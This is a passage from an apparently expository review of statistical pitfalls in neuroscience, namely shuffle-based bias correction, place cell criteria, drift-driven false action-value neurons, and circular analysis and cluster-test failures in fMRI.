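Some researchers combine several shuffles. *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* counted a mouse neuron as a place cell only if its index exceeded 95% of the shuffled values in each of three tests. One test separated the times of the calcium events from the mouse's positions, one rearranged the intervals between events, and one scattered the events at random. Requiring all three protects against a null that is too easy to beat. The combined error rate is still higher than the product of the three 5% error rates, because all three tests use the same observed index, and a cell that passes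 one by chance is likely to pass the others.

### Subtracting the shuffled value

A significance test does not correct the inflation in the index. Subtracting the average index computed on shuffled data, which is all bias, works well for an untuned cell but removes too much for a sharply tuned one.

This happens because the bias grows with the number of bins in which the cell can fire. The tuned cell in the table fires in only five bins, so with 30 spikes its index is 0.10 bits too high. Shuffling spreads its spikes over all 20 bins, where the bias is 0.53 bits. Subtracting that bias from the measured index gives 2.10 − 0.53 = 1.57 bits, more than a fifth below the true value of 2.

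Sheintuch and colleagues therefore subtract only a fraction $k$ of the shuffled value and estimate $k$ separately for each cell. They assume that the bias of the real index is the same fraction of the shuffled index at any recording length $t$:

$$I_{\text{naive}}(t)-I_{\text{true}}=k\,I_{\text{shuffle}}(t)$$

The researcher computes both values for the full recording, of length $t_2$, and for shorter samples of it, of length $t_1$. This gives two equations. Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown true value and leaves

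$$k=\frac{I_{\text{naive}}(t_1)-I_{\text{naive}}(t_2)}{I_{\text{shuffle}}(t_1)-I_{\text{shuffle}}(t_2)}$$

and the corrected index is

$$I_{\text{true}}=I_{\text{naive}}(t_2)-k\,I_{\text{shuffle}}(t_2)$$

In the table, halving the data from 30 spikes to 15 raises the tuned cell's index by 0.11 bits and the shuffled index by 0.50, so $k$ is 0.22. The corrected value is 2.10 − 0.22 × 0.53 = 1.98 bits. For an untuned cell, both indices rise by the same amount on average, so $k$ is about 1 and the method reduces to plain subtraction.

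The team tested this on simulated place cells whose true index they knew, using the paths of the real mice. The scaled correction reached 90% of the true value with less than 6 minutes of data. Plain subtraction reached only 86% with the full 20 minutes. The average errors for individual cells were:

| Method | Average error, bits per spike |
|---|---|
| No correction | +0.26 |
| Plain subtraction | −0.21 |
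| Scaled subtraction | −0.04 |
| Quadratic extrapolation | +0.18 |
| Bounded extrapolation | −0.05 |

Quadratic extrapolation, described in the previous section, fits a curve that goes to infinity as the recording gets shorter, but the index itself has a maximum. The bounded version therefore fits $a+b/(1+ct)$, where $a$ is the corrected index.

A single cell's value remains imprecise even after the average error is removed. The scaled method's errors still had a standard deviation of 0.27 bits, about the same as the difference between two simulated recordings of the same cell.

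To test the corrections on real cells, the researchers joined six sessions into a two-hour recording, in which the bias should be very small, and tried to recover the index of the full recording from 20 minutes of data. For 947 place cells, scaled subtraction underestimated the index by 0.05 bits on average, and plain subtraction by 0.17 bits. These cells had to be active in at least five of the six sessions, so this check probably left out many of the quietest cells, where correction is hardest. Those cells are also the most exposed to selection bias, because a quiet cell passes the significance test only if its index is unusually high. Subtracting an average bias does not remove the part of that index that is due to chance.

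### What a z-score measures

Souza and colleagues instead used shuffles to convert each measure to a z-score, subtracting the average shuffled value and dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled values. They compared each measure with how accurately a decoder could predict a rat's position from the cell's firing. In one example session, the raw index in bits per spike explained under 1% of the variation in log decoding accuracy, while mutual information explained 67%. As z-scores, the two measures explained about the same amount.

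The raw index also ranked cells very differently from mutual information. The top 40% of cells on each measure typically overlapped by less than 20%, which is less than two random selections of that size would. Souza and colleagues attribute this to the index's bias toward cells with low firing rates. They suggest this bias may explain earlier reports that excitatory cells carry more spatial information than inhibitory cells, which fire much more often.

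But a z-score still depends on activity and recording time. For an untuned cell, both the average and the standard deviation of the index shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of spikes. A tuned cell's index settles at its true value, so dividing by the standard deviation gives a z-score that keeps growing with $n$. The cell that fires evenly over half of a 20-bin track has a z-score of about 20 after 100 spikes and about 43 after 200, although its tuning is the same. Sheintuch and colleagues found that z-scores in their recordings rose with both session length and firing rate.

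A z-score therefore measures how strong the evidence for tuning is, but it is a poor measure of how sharp the tuning is. It may predict decoding well partly because an active cell gives a decoder more spikes to use. To compare z-scores between cells or sessions, researchers first need to equalise the amount of data and the firing rates, for example by discarding some spikes.

### How many cells are place cells?

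The share of cells that count as place cells depends heavily on the method. *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells* (Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) applied four published methods to the same recordings from four mice in a virtual corridor. *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans* (Zhang, Donoghue and colleagues, 2026) compared three criteria on recordings from four rats and 19 epilepsy patients. One criterion was analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation in firing between positions with the variation between passes through the same position.

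| Recordings | Criterion | Cells that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | Spatial information above 95% of shuffles | 47.0% |
| Mice | Peak activity above 99% of shuffles | 34.5% |
| Mice | Similar activity map in both halves of the session | 16.5% |
| Mice | A distinct field, active on at least 20% of laps | 3.9% |
| Rats | ANOVA, permutation test | 83.5% |
| Rats | Skaggs index, permutation test | 74.0% |
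| Rats | Skaggs index above 0.25 bits | 66.9% |
| Humans | ANOVA, permutation test | 14.1% |
| Humans | Skaggs index, permutation test | 15.5% |
| Humans | Skaggs index above 0.25 bits | 10.1% |

Only 1.1% of the mouse cells passed all four tests. That figure could not have exceeded 3.9%, the share that passed the strictest test, but the overlaps between pairs of methods were also small. Only the information and peak methods agreed significantly more often than expected by chance. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a place cell. For example, Grijseels and colleagues found cells whose fields moved during the session. These cells carry information about position but fail a test of stability, and using a better null distribution would not settle whether they should count as place cells.

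A more basic problem is that untuned cells can pass the fixed threshold. On a 20-bin track, an untuned cell with 50 spikes has an average index of about 0.3 bits, so it will often pass a threshold of 0.25. In the human recordings, the permutation tests on the index and on ANOVA selected mostly the same cells, but about nine in ten of the cells above the fixed threshold failed the ANOVA test. Zhang and colleagues warn that the index can overestimate tuning in sparsely firing cells and recommend permutation tests over fixed thresholds.

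Grid cells fire at many places arranged in a regular triangular pattern, and testing for them requires a different null. Researchers give each cell a grid score for how regular its pattern is and usually compare it with scores from shuffled spikes. *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries* notes that this shuffling destroys all spatial tuning. A cell that scores higher than the shuffled spikes therefore has some spatial tuning, but its firing fields may have lined up in a grid by chance. The study instead resampled the spike trains in a way that kept part of the spatial pattern, as one step in a stricter selection. Of 1,332 recorded units, 308 passed the whole selection.

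*Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex*, a study of mice, still used the usual shuffle. It counted a unit as a grid cell if its score exceeded 0.468, the 95th percentile of 115,000 pooled shuffled scores, in at least one session of a recording block. If an unrelated unit had a 5% chance of passing in each session, it would have a 14% chance of passing at least once in three independent sessions. Because the shuffled scores were pooled, the 5% rate also holds only for the average unit. If the shuffled scores of quiet cells vary more widely, those cells will pass more than 5% of the time.

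## Action-value neurons: a disputed finding and the null that tested it

An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular action, such as turning left. In many theories of learning, the brain stores these values and compares them to make a choice. Several prominent studies reported that roughly 10 to 40% of neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from reward, track the value of a single action. In 2018, Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein argued in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* that neurons unrelated to the task could produce similar percentages.

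### The regression behind the claim

In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions. Each action pays off with a certain probability, and the probabilities change from one block of trials to the next. Nobody can observe what the animal expects, so researchers infer it from the choices with a model, usually Q-learning. After each trial, the model updates the value of the chosen action $i$ and leaves the other value alone:

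$$Q_i(t+1)=Q_i(t)+\alpha\,[R(t)-Q_i(t)]$$

Here $R(t)$ is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one outcome moves the value. The probability of choosing action 1 depends on the difference between the two values:

$$P(1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(Q_1-Q_2)}}$$

Researchers find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best explain the animal's choices, calculate both values for every trial, and fit each neuron's spike count $s(t)$ with

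$$s(t)=b_0+b_1Q_1(t)+b_2Q_2(t)+\epsilon(t)$$

Dividing each coefficient by its standard error gives a t-value. If a neuron is unrelated to the task, each t-value should exceed 2 in absolute value only about 5% of the time. A neuron counts as an action-value neuron if exactly one of its two t-values exceeds that threshold, so 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of unrelated neurons should qualify by chance.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein first applied this method to simulated neurons that tracked one action value, in sessions of four blocks and about 174 trials. It identified 42% of them and missed the rest mainly because their spike counts were too noisy.

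### Neurons that drift at random

They then simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, starting at 2.5 spikes per second and changing by a small random amount on every trial. Although these neurons had nothing to do with the task, 42% of them also passed. When the rates stayed constant, slightly under 10% passed, as expected.

The cause is the slow drift described in the first section. Action values change gradually as the animal learns, and the simulated firing rates also changed gradually, but the regression calculates its standard errors as if the trials were independent.

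A standard approximation shows how large the error can be. Suppose that trials $k$ apart correlate by $a^k$ in one series and by $b^k$ in the other. If the two series are unrelated, the variance of the correlation between them over $T$ trials is about

$$\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}$$

instead of $1/T$. With $a=b=0.9$, the second factor is 9.5, so 200 trials are worth about 21 independent ones, and about half of all unrelated neurons will have a t-value above 2. If either $a$ or $b$ is zero, the factor is 1 and the ordinary test is sound. An experimenter therefore needs to randomise only one of the two series.

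*Response outcome gates the effect of spontaneous cortical state fluctuations on perceptual decisions* (Reato, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2023) connects this problem to limited-sampling bias, because slow signals leave few effectively independent samples.

The drift can be hard to see in the spike counts. In the example above, if drift accounts for a fifth of the variance in the counts, the correlation between neighbouring trials is only 0.18, but about 22% of unrelated neurons still pass the test for a given action value.

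Making the experiment longer by doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the false positives either, and for random-walk neurons theory predicts that false positives increase with the number of trials. As the recording gets longer, the calculated standard error shrinks but the chance correlation does not.

### Real neurons paired with unrelated sessions

Real neurons need not follow a random walk, so Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also paired real recordings with action values from simulated sessions. Of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 36% passed as action-value neurons. So did 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, which were hearing tones and making no choices, and 43% of 214 neurons from the nucleus accumbens (part of the striatum) and the neighbouring ventral pallidum.

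Some earlier studies had taken precautions against drift. One shuffled the spike counts within each block, and another added the spike counts from previous trials to the regression. Both methods misclassified too many unrelated neurons as action-value neurons. A further suggestion was to run every block twice and discard neurons that fired differently the second time. This should have left 2% false positives, but 18% of random-walk neurons and 12% of the motor-cortex neurons still passed.

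### Session permutation

For existing recordings, they proposed session permutation, the method mentioned earlier, which pairs neurons with behaviour from other sessions. A neuron that tracks an action value should correlate more strongly with the values from its own session than with those from other sessions. The researcher regresses the neuron's spike counts on the action values from every session and uses the resulting t-values as the null distribution.

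Ito and Doya had recorded the 214 neurons during a real choice task for a 2009 study. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein now paired the neurons with the rats' own choices and analyzed each neuron's activity separately in three phases of the experiment, which gave 642 cases. At a threshold of 0.01, the ordinary regression classified 32% of the cases (about 205) as action-value neurons. With session permutation, the share fell to 3.6% (about 23), compared with about 13 cases expected by chance.

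This is strong evidence that drift had inflated the original count, but weaker evidence that the neurons carry no action values. In simulations at the looser threshold of 0.05, session permutation detected only 29% of true action-value neurons. If one neuron in ten tracked an action value, the share of neurons passing the test might rise by only two or three percentage points. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein say they do not claim that the striatum lacks action values.

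For new experiments, they recommend randomly varying the pair of reward probabilities from trial to trial, with a colour to show the animal which pair applies. After the animal has learned, researchers can regress the spike counts on the true reward probabilities, which no longer drift. Regressing on the *estimated* action values would bring the problem back, because the estimates still change gradually with learning.

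### Neurons that track a related variable

A neuron can also pass because it tracks something correlated with an action value. The most likely candidate is the policy, the probability of choosing one action over the other. An animal can learn a policy without calculating any action values, by becoming more likely to repeat an action that was rewarded.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner whose only stored quantity was its inclination towards action 1. They fitted Q-learning to its choices and obtained action values that the learner had never computed. They then simulated neurons that tracked the learner's policy, and the analysis misclassified 38% of them as action-value neurons.

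A policy neuron correlates with both action values, positively with one and negatively with the other. But its spike counts are noisy, so often only one of the correlations reaches significance. Under the standard criterion, the other then counts as absent, although it may just be too weak to detect. Adding the animal's choice to the regression barely helped, and 36% of the neurons still met the criterion.

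A better test uses the sum and the difference of the two values. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ have equal variance, $Q_1+Q_2$ and $Q_1-Q_2$ are uncorrelated. A policy neuron should correlate only with the difference, and a neuron that tracks the overall reward on offer should correlate only with the sum. An action-value neuron should correlate with both. The table shows how many simulated neurons each method classified as action-value neurons.

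| Simulated neurons | Ordinary regression | Session permutation | Randomly mixed trials | Mixed trials, sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track one action value | 42% | 29% | 59% | 32% |
| Follow a random walk | 42% | about 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| Track the policy | 38% | – | – | 5% |

About 5% of policy neurons pass the last test because they correlate with the sum by chance. Well over 5% of a study's neurons must therefore pass to support a claim of action values. Even then, a neuron that responds to a mixture such as $2Q_1+Q_2$ would pass, and whether it counts as an action-value neuron depends on the definition. Session permutation cannot settle this, because it only tests whether the neuron is related to the behaviour.

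### Nonsense correlations

In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule called correlations caused by drift "nonsense correlations". His example was the correlation between mortality rates and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. Economists have studied them for decades, but neuroscientists paid them little attention until recently.

*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds across repeats of an experiment, not just across time points within one session. By this definition, a single session counts as roughly one observation unless the researcher makes further assumptions.

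Harris tested ten methods on simulated sessions of 200 trials with ten neurons whose activity drifted. The behaviour to be predicted was either a block variable that switched between two values or a continuous variable that drifted like running speed. In the simulations below, the behaviour was unrelated to the neurons.

| Method | False positives, block variable | False positives, continuous variable |
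|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F-test | 100% | 100% |
| Prediction of randomly held-out trials | 100% | 100% |
| Prediction of held-out runs of trials | 54% | 92% |
| Prediction of later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift test | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Testing on held-out data did not solve the problem, because two slow trends that match by chance in the training trials often still match in the test trials.

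The linear shift test compares the middle of one series with the simultaneous part of the other, and then with parts up to $N$ steps earlier or later. This avoids joining the end of a recording to its beginning, as a cyclic shift does, usually creating an artificial jump. One of the series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change during the session. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) develops a conservative version that is valid for any measure of association. Its p-value is $m/(N+1)$, where $m$ is the number of the $2N+1$ positions, including the true one, at which the association is at least as strong as at the true one.

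Session permutation and pseudo-sessions also gave valid p-values in the simulations. Pseudo-sessions, described in the first section, are block sequences redrawn using the experimenter's random rule.

Meijer (2021) tried some of these methods on the 40,010 mouse neurons in the satirical study described earlier, *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*. The share that correlated with Bitcoin's price fell from about 70% to 34.7% after a Bonferroni correction, while shuffling the individual prices left 41.5%. Session permutation, which used prices from 1,000 other periods, gave 5.6%, and the linear shift test gave 4.2%. Controlling the false discovery rate then removed nearly all the remaining correlations.

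Another approach is to remove the slow trends before testing. Reato and colleagues predicted each signal from the previous ten trials and analysed only the unpredicted part, called the innovation. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, researchers decoded changes in value from changes in neural activity. This approach works perfectly for a pure random walk, because each step is independent of the last. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) finds that ordinary permutation fails on the walks themselves but is valid on their steps. But in real recordings, a simple model of past activity cannot remove the sudden change when an electrode loses a cell, and Harris still found too many false positives after this kind of correction.

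### The reply from the experimenters

Some of the researchers whose earlier studies had been criticised reanalysed their recordings in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021). The data came from 27 rats that had chosen between two arms of a maze in 383 sessions. The neurons were from eight brain areas, including three parts of the striatum.

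They applied four tests. One used session permutation and another used pseudo-sessions. They could not redraw the rats' choices by a known rule, so they simulated new behaviour for the pseudo-sessions with learning models fitted to each animal. The other two tests used phase randomisation, which splits a neuron's activity over the session into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. The result has the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations, but they occur at different times. One of these two tests also preserves the original distribution of spike counts.

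On simulated neurons unrelated to the task, all four tests gave about 5% false positives. On the real neurons, the share classified as action-value neurons was substantially lower than with ordinary regression. With pseudo-sessions and both forms of phase randomisation, that share was still significantly above chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation gave lower shares, but these were still above chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

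Shin and colleagues suspect that session permutation is too strict for their task. The better arm switched sides after every block of about 40 trials, so action values rose and fell in a similar rhythm in every session. The values were similar in sessions that began with the same better arm and roughly opposite in the others. A neuron that tracked action values would therefore also correlate strongly with the values from other sessions, and could fail the test. Pseudo-sessions with the same block structure have this problem too. An overly strict test misses real action-value neurons but does not produce false positives, so the neurons that passed session permutation are the best evidence in the reply.

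They prefer phase randomisation, but the case for it is weaker. In Harris's simulations it produced far more false positives than the linear shift test, partly because it forces the end of each artificial series to meet its beginning. The two results probably differ because the simulated neurons behaved differently. Harris's neurons drifted over the whole session and sometimes changed rate abruptly. In the simulation by Shin and colleagues, a neuron's underlying rate correlated by only about 0.11 with its rate ten trials later. They had matched the correlation between neighbouring trials to real data, but slow drift can be present even when that correlation is low, as the calculation above showed. Their 5% result is therefore weak evidence about drift that lasts for a whole block or longer.

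Their test of whether an area had more significant neurons than expected by chance also treated neurons as independent. Neurons recorded together share one sequence of choices, and often the same drift, so false positives tend to cluster and the test probably overstates the significance of an area's total.

On the policy question, Shin and colleagues found in their reply that 0 to 23% of the rats' action-value neurons, depending on the area, correlated with neither the sum nor the difference of the values, and 6 to 25% correlated with both. Five of the eight rat areas represented the sum and difference together more strongly than the individual action values. They conclude that neurons combine these variables in continuously varying proportions. This supports the claim that these areas carry information about value, but weakens the case for a distinct class of action-value neurons.

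### Pseudo-sessions in routine use

Meshulam and colleagues, a collaboration that includes Harris and Meijer, published a brain-wide map in 2025 that used nulls of this kind from the start. Mice reported whether a stimulus appeared on the left or right, and one side was more likely for blocks of 20 to 100 trials. To test whether neural activity in a region predicted the stimulus side, the team usually generated 200 pseudo-sessions.

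The mouse's choices needed a different null because the experimenters had not set them. The team fitted a model of each mouse's decisions and used it to simulate choices for the stimuli in the pseudo-sessions. Wheel movements were too complex to simulate well, so the team used movements from other mice instead. They then controlled the false discovery rate at 1% across 201 regions.

For single neurons, they shuffled trial labels within blocks, keeping the other task variables fixed. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had shown that within-block shuffling fails for action values, which change gradually within a block. This shuffling is much safer for the stimulus side, which the experimenters drew independently on each trial within a block. About 0.5% of neurons were sensitive to the stimulus side.

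The chance level for that figure is less certain. A neuron had to pass one test at 0.001 and another at 0.05, and the team multiplied the two to get a false-positive rate of 0.005%. But both tests used the same spikes, so a neuron that passes one by chance is more likely to pass the other, and the true rate could be as high as 0.1%. The overall figure of 0.5% is still well above that, but a region with only one or two sensitive neurons could wrongly appear significant.

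### Where the dispute stands

Newer recordings suggest that drift does not account for all the action-value signals in the striatum. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) recorded 5,109 striatal units in eight mice that worked for direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons. They tested each neuron against null distributions that preserved the slow correlations, and 20.2% significantly encoded action values. The share was highest in the middle part of the caudoputamen, the main body of the striatum (27.3%), and lowest in the nucleus accumbens (13.6%). About two thirds of the neurons in the 2018 reanalysis came from the nucleus accumbens, which may partly explain why so few of them passed its test.

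The policy problem remains unsolved. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues fitted the mice's choices with models that calculate action values and with models that learn a policy directly. Both fitted about equally well and gave similar trial-by-trial estimates, and the task was not designed to distinguish them. Many striatal neurons seem to track something related to value, but it is unclear whether that is the value of an individual action.

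## Brain-scan voxels: choosing the best and measuring them on the same data

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in neural activity. A single scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of voxels, and researchers usually test each voxel separately for a response to the task. Searching so many voxels leads to both chance hits and selection bias.

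### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with 12 seconds of rest, and the team tested every voxel for a difference in signal between the two.

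Of the 8,064 voxels, 16 differed at p < 0.001, though chance alone should produce only about eight. Several formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. The excess is unsurprising because standard processing blurs the image, so neighbouring voxels share noise and false positives cluster together. The team also did not correct for correlation between successive images, the kind of error that has led to neurons being wrongly identified as encoding action values.

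They then tried two corrections, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and one that limited the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the image. No voxels passed either one, even at a lenient level of 0.25. For all 16 to pass Benjamini–Hochberg at that level, their largest p-value could be no more than (16/8,064) × 0.25, or about 0.0005.

Every major software package already offered such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues found that 347 of 490 fMRI studies from five journals in 2008 had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters had. Many others used a stricter threshold, such as 0.001, and ignored very small clusters. The error rate of that rule is unknown, because researchers applied the same cutoffs whether they tested 15,000 voxels or 45,000. Méloux and colleagues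 later named their paper on false positives in AI interpretability after the salmon.

### Selection when every true effect is zero

Selecting voxels and measuring them on the same data causes selection bias, which correcting for multiple tests does not remove. Neuroscientists call this practice circular analysis.

Suppose a researcher searches 10,000 voxels for ones that respond more to faces than to houses, and none of them distinguishes the two. The session has two halves, each with 50 faces and 50 houses, and a voxel's signal varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1%. Within one half, the difference between a voxel's average responses to faces and houses has a standard error of $\sqrt{1/50+1/50}$, or 0.2%.

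The researcher keeps the voxels that pass a one-sided test at 0.001 in the first half, which requires a difference of at least 0.62%. About ten voxels pass, and their average difference in that half is 0.67%. In the second half the noise is new, so the same ten voxels average zero, with a standard error of about 0.06% if their noise is independent. Using the whole session for both selection and measurement would reduce each voxel's standard error to 0.14%, but the selected voxels would still show an average difference of 0.48%.

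The same calculation works for voxels that do respond. If the true difference is $\mu$, the standard error is $\sigma$ and the cutoff is $c$, the voxels that pass have an average estimate of

$$\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

| True difference | Share of voxels that pass | Average in the half used for selection | Average in the other half |
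|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.67% | 0% |
| 0.4% | 14% | 0.72% | 0.4% |
| 0.8% | 82% | 0.86% | 0.8% |
| 1.2% | 99.8% | 1.20% | 1.2% |

In the half of the data used for selection, voxels with no true difference look almost as selective as voxels with a true difference of 0.4%. When the true difference is very large, nearly every voxel passes, so selection adds almost no bias.

### Implausibly high correlations

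Many fMRI studies of emotion and personality reported correlations above 0.8 between people's brain activity and their traits. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, argued that such values should be very rare. Noise in either measurement weakens a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A\times\text{reliability}_B}$$

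Reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same people. Vul and colleagues estimated it at no more than about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI. Even a perfect relationship between the two should therefore give a measured correlation of just under 0.75 on average. One study had reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and a brain region's response to angry speech.

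Vul et al. (2009) asked researchers how they had calculated the correlations in 55 brain-imaging articles, and received replies for 53. In 28 of these studies, the researchers had correlated a trait with activity in every voxel, selected the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from these 28 studies.

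To show how large the bias could be, Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with ten subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. In such an experiment, a voxel passes a one-sided test at 0.01 only if its correlation with the trait is at least 0.72, and about 100 voxels will pass by chance. Averaging the activity of these voxels before computing the correlation raises it further, because the noise unrelated to the trait partly cancels. If the voxels' noise is independent, the correlation after averaging is close to 1.

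Selection can also create a difference between groups. In one study, the correlation between self-reported jealousy and insula activity was 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In a second region, it was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the insula voxel for its correlation in men and the second region for its correlation in women, so selection inflated only the higher correlation in each region.

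The studies that avoided circular analysis typically reported correlations of around 0.6. Vul and colleagues warned against assuming that the other studies would have found similar values without it. With such small samples, correlations far below 0.5 would often not have been statistically significant and would have gone unpublished.

### How common circular analysis was

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) examined all 134 fMRI papers published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 papers (42%), and another 20 had too little detail to judge. The circular result was sometimes a side issue and the distortion may often have been small, so they did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 papers were wrong.

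The bias can also be very large, as they showed with scans of people who viewed pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select voxels that differed between any two conditions, and only afterwards split the data, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers.

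The team split the data into training and test runs only after using both to select voxels, so the selected voxels were those whose noise happened to match in the two sets. When the team selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant, so the original analysis had exaggerated a real effect. Accuracy for the task fell to chance, so the original result for the task was an artifact of the selection.

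Correcting for multiple tests does not prevent bias in later comparisons on the same data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They located it with a properly corrected test of A against D, then compared A with B inside it. That comparison was significant at 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of about 5, because the first test was more likely to select voxels whose noise raised their response to A. Even selecting voxels by the sum of their responses to A and B can bias the difference if one condition has more trials. The average for the condition with fewer trials is noisier, so voxels selected because of noise tend to have an inflated response to that condition.

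The same error affects recordings of single cells. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which researchers find no overall change in firing after a manipulation, then split the neurons by their activity before it. The initially less active neurons appear to increase their firing and the more active ones appear to decrease it. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because extreme measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones. Interpretability researchers make a similar selection when they name a model neuron after the texts that activate it most.

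### The replies

In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended the criticised studies, one of which Lieberman had co-written. They argued that testing every voxel in the brain is a valid one-step method for finding regions related to a trait, and that Vul and colleagues, in their survey, had mistaken the later plotting of the data for a second test.

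This is a good defence of the claim that a relationship exists, provided the correction for multiple tests is sound. Vul and colleagues agreed in principle but doubted some of the corrections. Several studies had treated any cluster of at least ten neighbouring voxels with p < 0.005 as significant. Vul and colleagues calculated that, with the scan settings of one of these studies, pure noise would produce such a cluster in nearly every experiment, and that the minimum size should have been 41 voxels. However, only two papers were known to have made this error by the time they answered their critics, according to Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back*.

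The defence does not show that the correlations are as large as reported. A correlation of 0.96 would mean that activity in one region accounts for 92% of the variation in a trait. A correlation of 0.1 would mean it accounts for only 1%, and could arise indirectly, for example through coffee drinking.

Nichols and Poline's *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009) called the criticism overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on sound tests. Nichols, Vul and three other researchers later answered a shared list of questions in Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues' *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. All five agreed that circular analysis was a problem. Nichols thought that it often biased effect sizes but caused very few false positives, and that failure to correct for multiple tests caused more. He would let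 researchers publish a circular estimate if they labelled it clearly and had detected the effect with a valid test. Vul would not, because readers cannot tell how inflated the estimate is.

Vul and colleagues recommended selecting voxels with half of each person's scans and measuring the correlation with the other half. This removes the effect of scanner noise on the selection, but Nichols pointed out that it does not make the halves independent for claims about a population. If the people in a study with high activity in some voxel happen to be the more anxious ones, the chance correlation will appear in both halves. Vul agreed that a claim about a fixed location in people's brains needs new subjects.

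### False positives in standard cluster tests

A corrected search is valid only if the correction works, and one of the most common corrections turned out to be unreliable. In a cluster test, researchers keep all voxels that pass an initial threshold, then check whether any group of neighbouring voxels among them is larger than noise would produce. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested this method in *Cluster failure*, using real scans of people at rest. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task, so any group effect they found was false. They ran three million such analyses with three widely used software packages.

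At most 5% of the analyses should have produced a false cluster. With an initial threshold of p = 0.01, the rate was 50% or more in some settings. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), the team's earlier report, found rates of up to 60%. With a threshold of 0.001, the rate was much lower but still usually above 5%. Tests of individual voxels were, if anything, too strict. The extra false clusters probably arose because noise in distant voxels is more strongly correlated than the software assumed and because smoothness varies across the brain, so chance clusters are often larger than expected. Permutation tests avoid these assumptions and were accurate in most cases.

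Flandin and Friston replied in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that cluster tests fail only when the initial threshold is too lenient, and that this was already well known. That is a fair defence of the theory, but many researchers had used such a threshold anyway.

*Cluster failure* implied that the problem cast doubt on some 40,000 studies, and newspapers repeated the number. In NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols regretted the figure, explaining that it was an estimate of the size of the entire fMRI literature. He estimated that 80% of those papers contained original data, 59% of these corrected for multiple tests, 79% of the corrected studies used cluster tests, and 24% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves about 3,600 papers. The journal first declined to publish a correction because it concerned interpretation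 rather than fact, but later agreed.

The same figures imply that about 13,000 papers had made no correction at all. Nichols did not consider either group of papers entirely wrong, since a strong effect would still appear under a better test. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) explained that a 70% chance of at least one false positive does not mean that 70% of positives are false, because a study may also find many real effects.

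### Nulls that are too easy to reject

A finding can pass all these checks and still add little. Rubinov (2023) argues in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* that researchers often test a new idea against a null distribution that leaves out facts they already know. They then reject the null because of those facts, but treat the rejection as evidence for the new idea.

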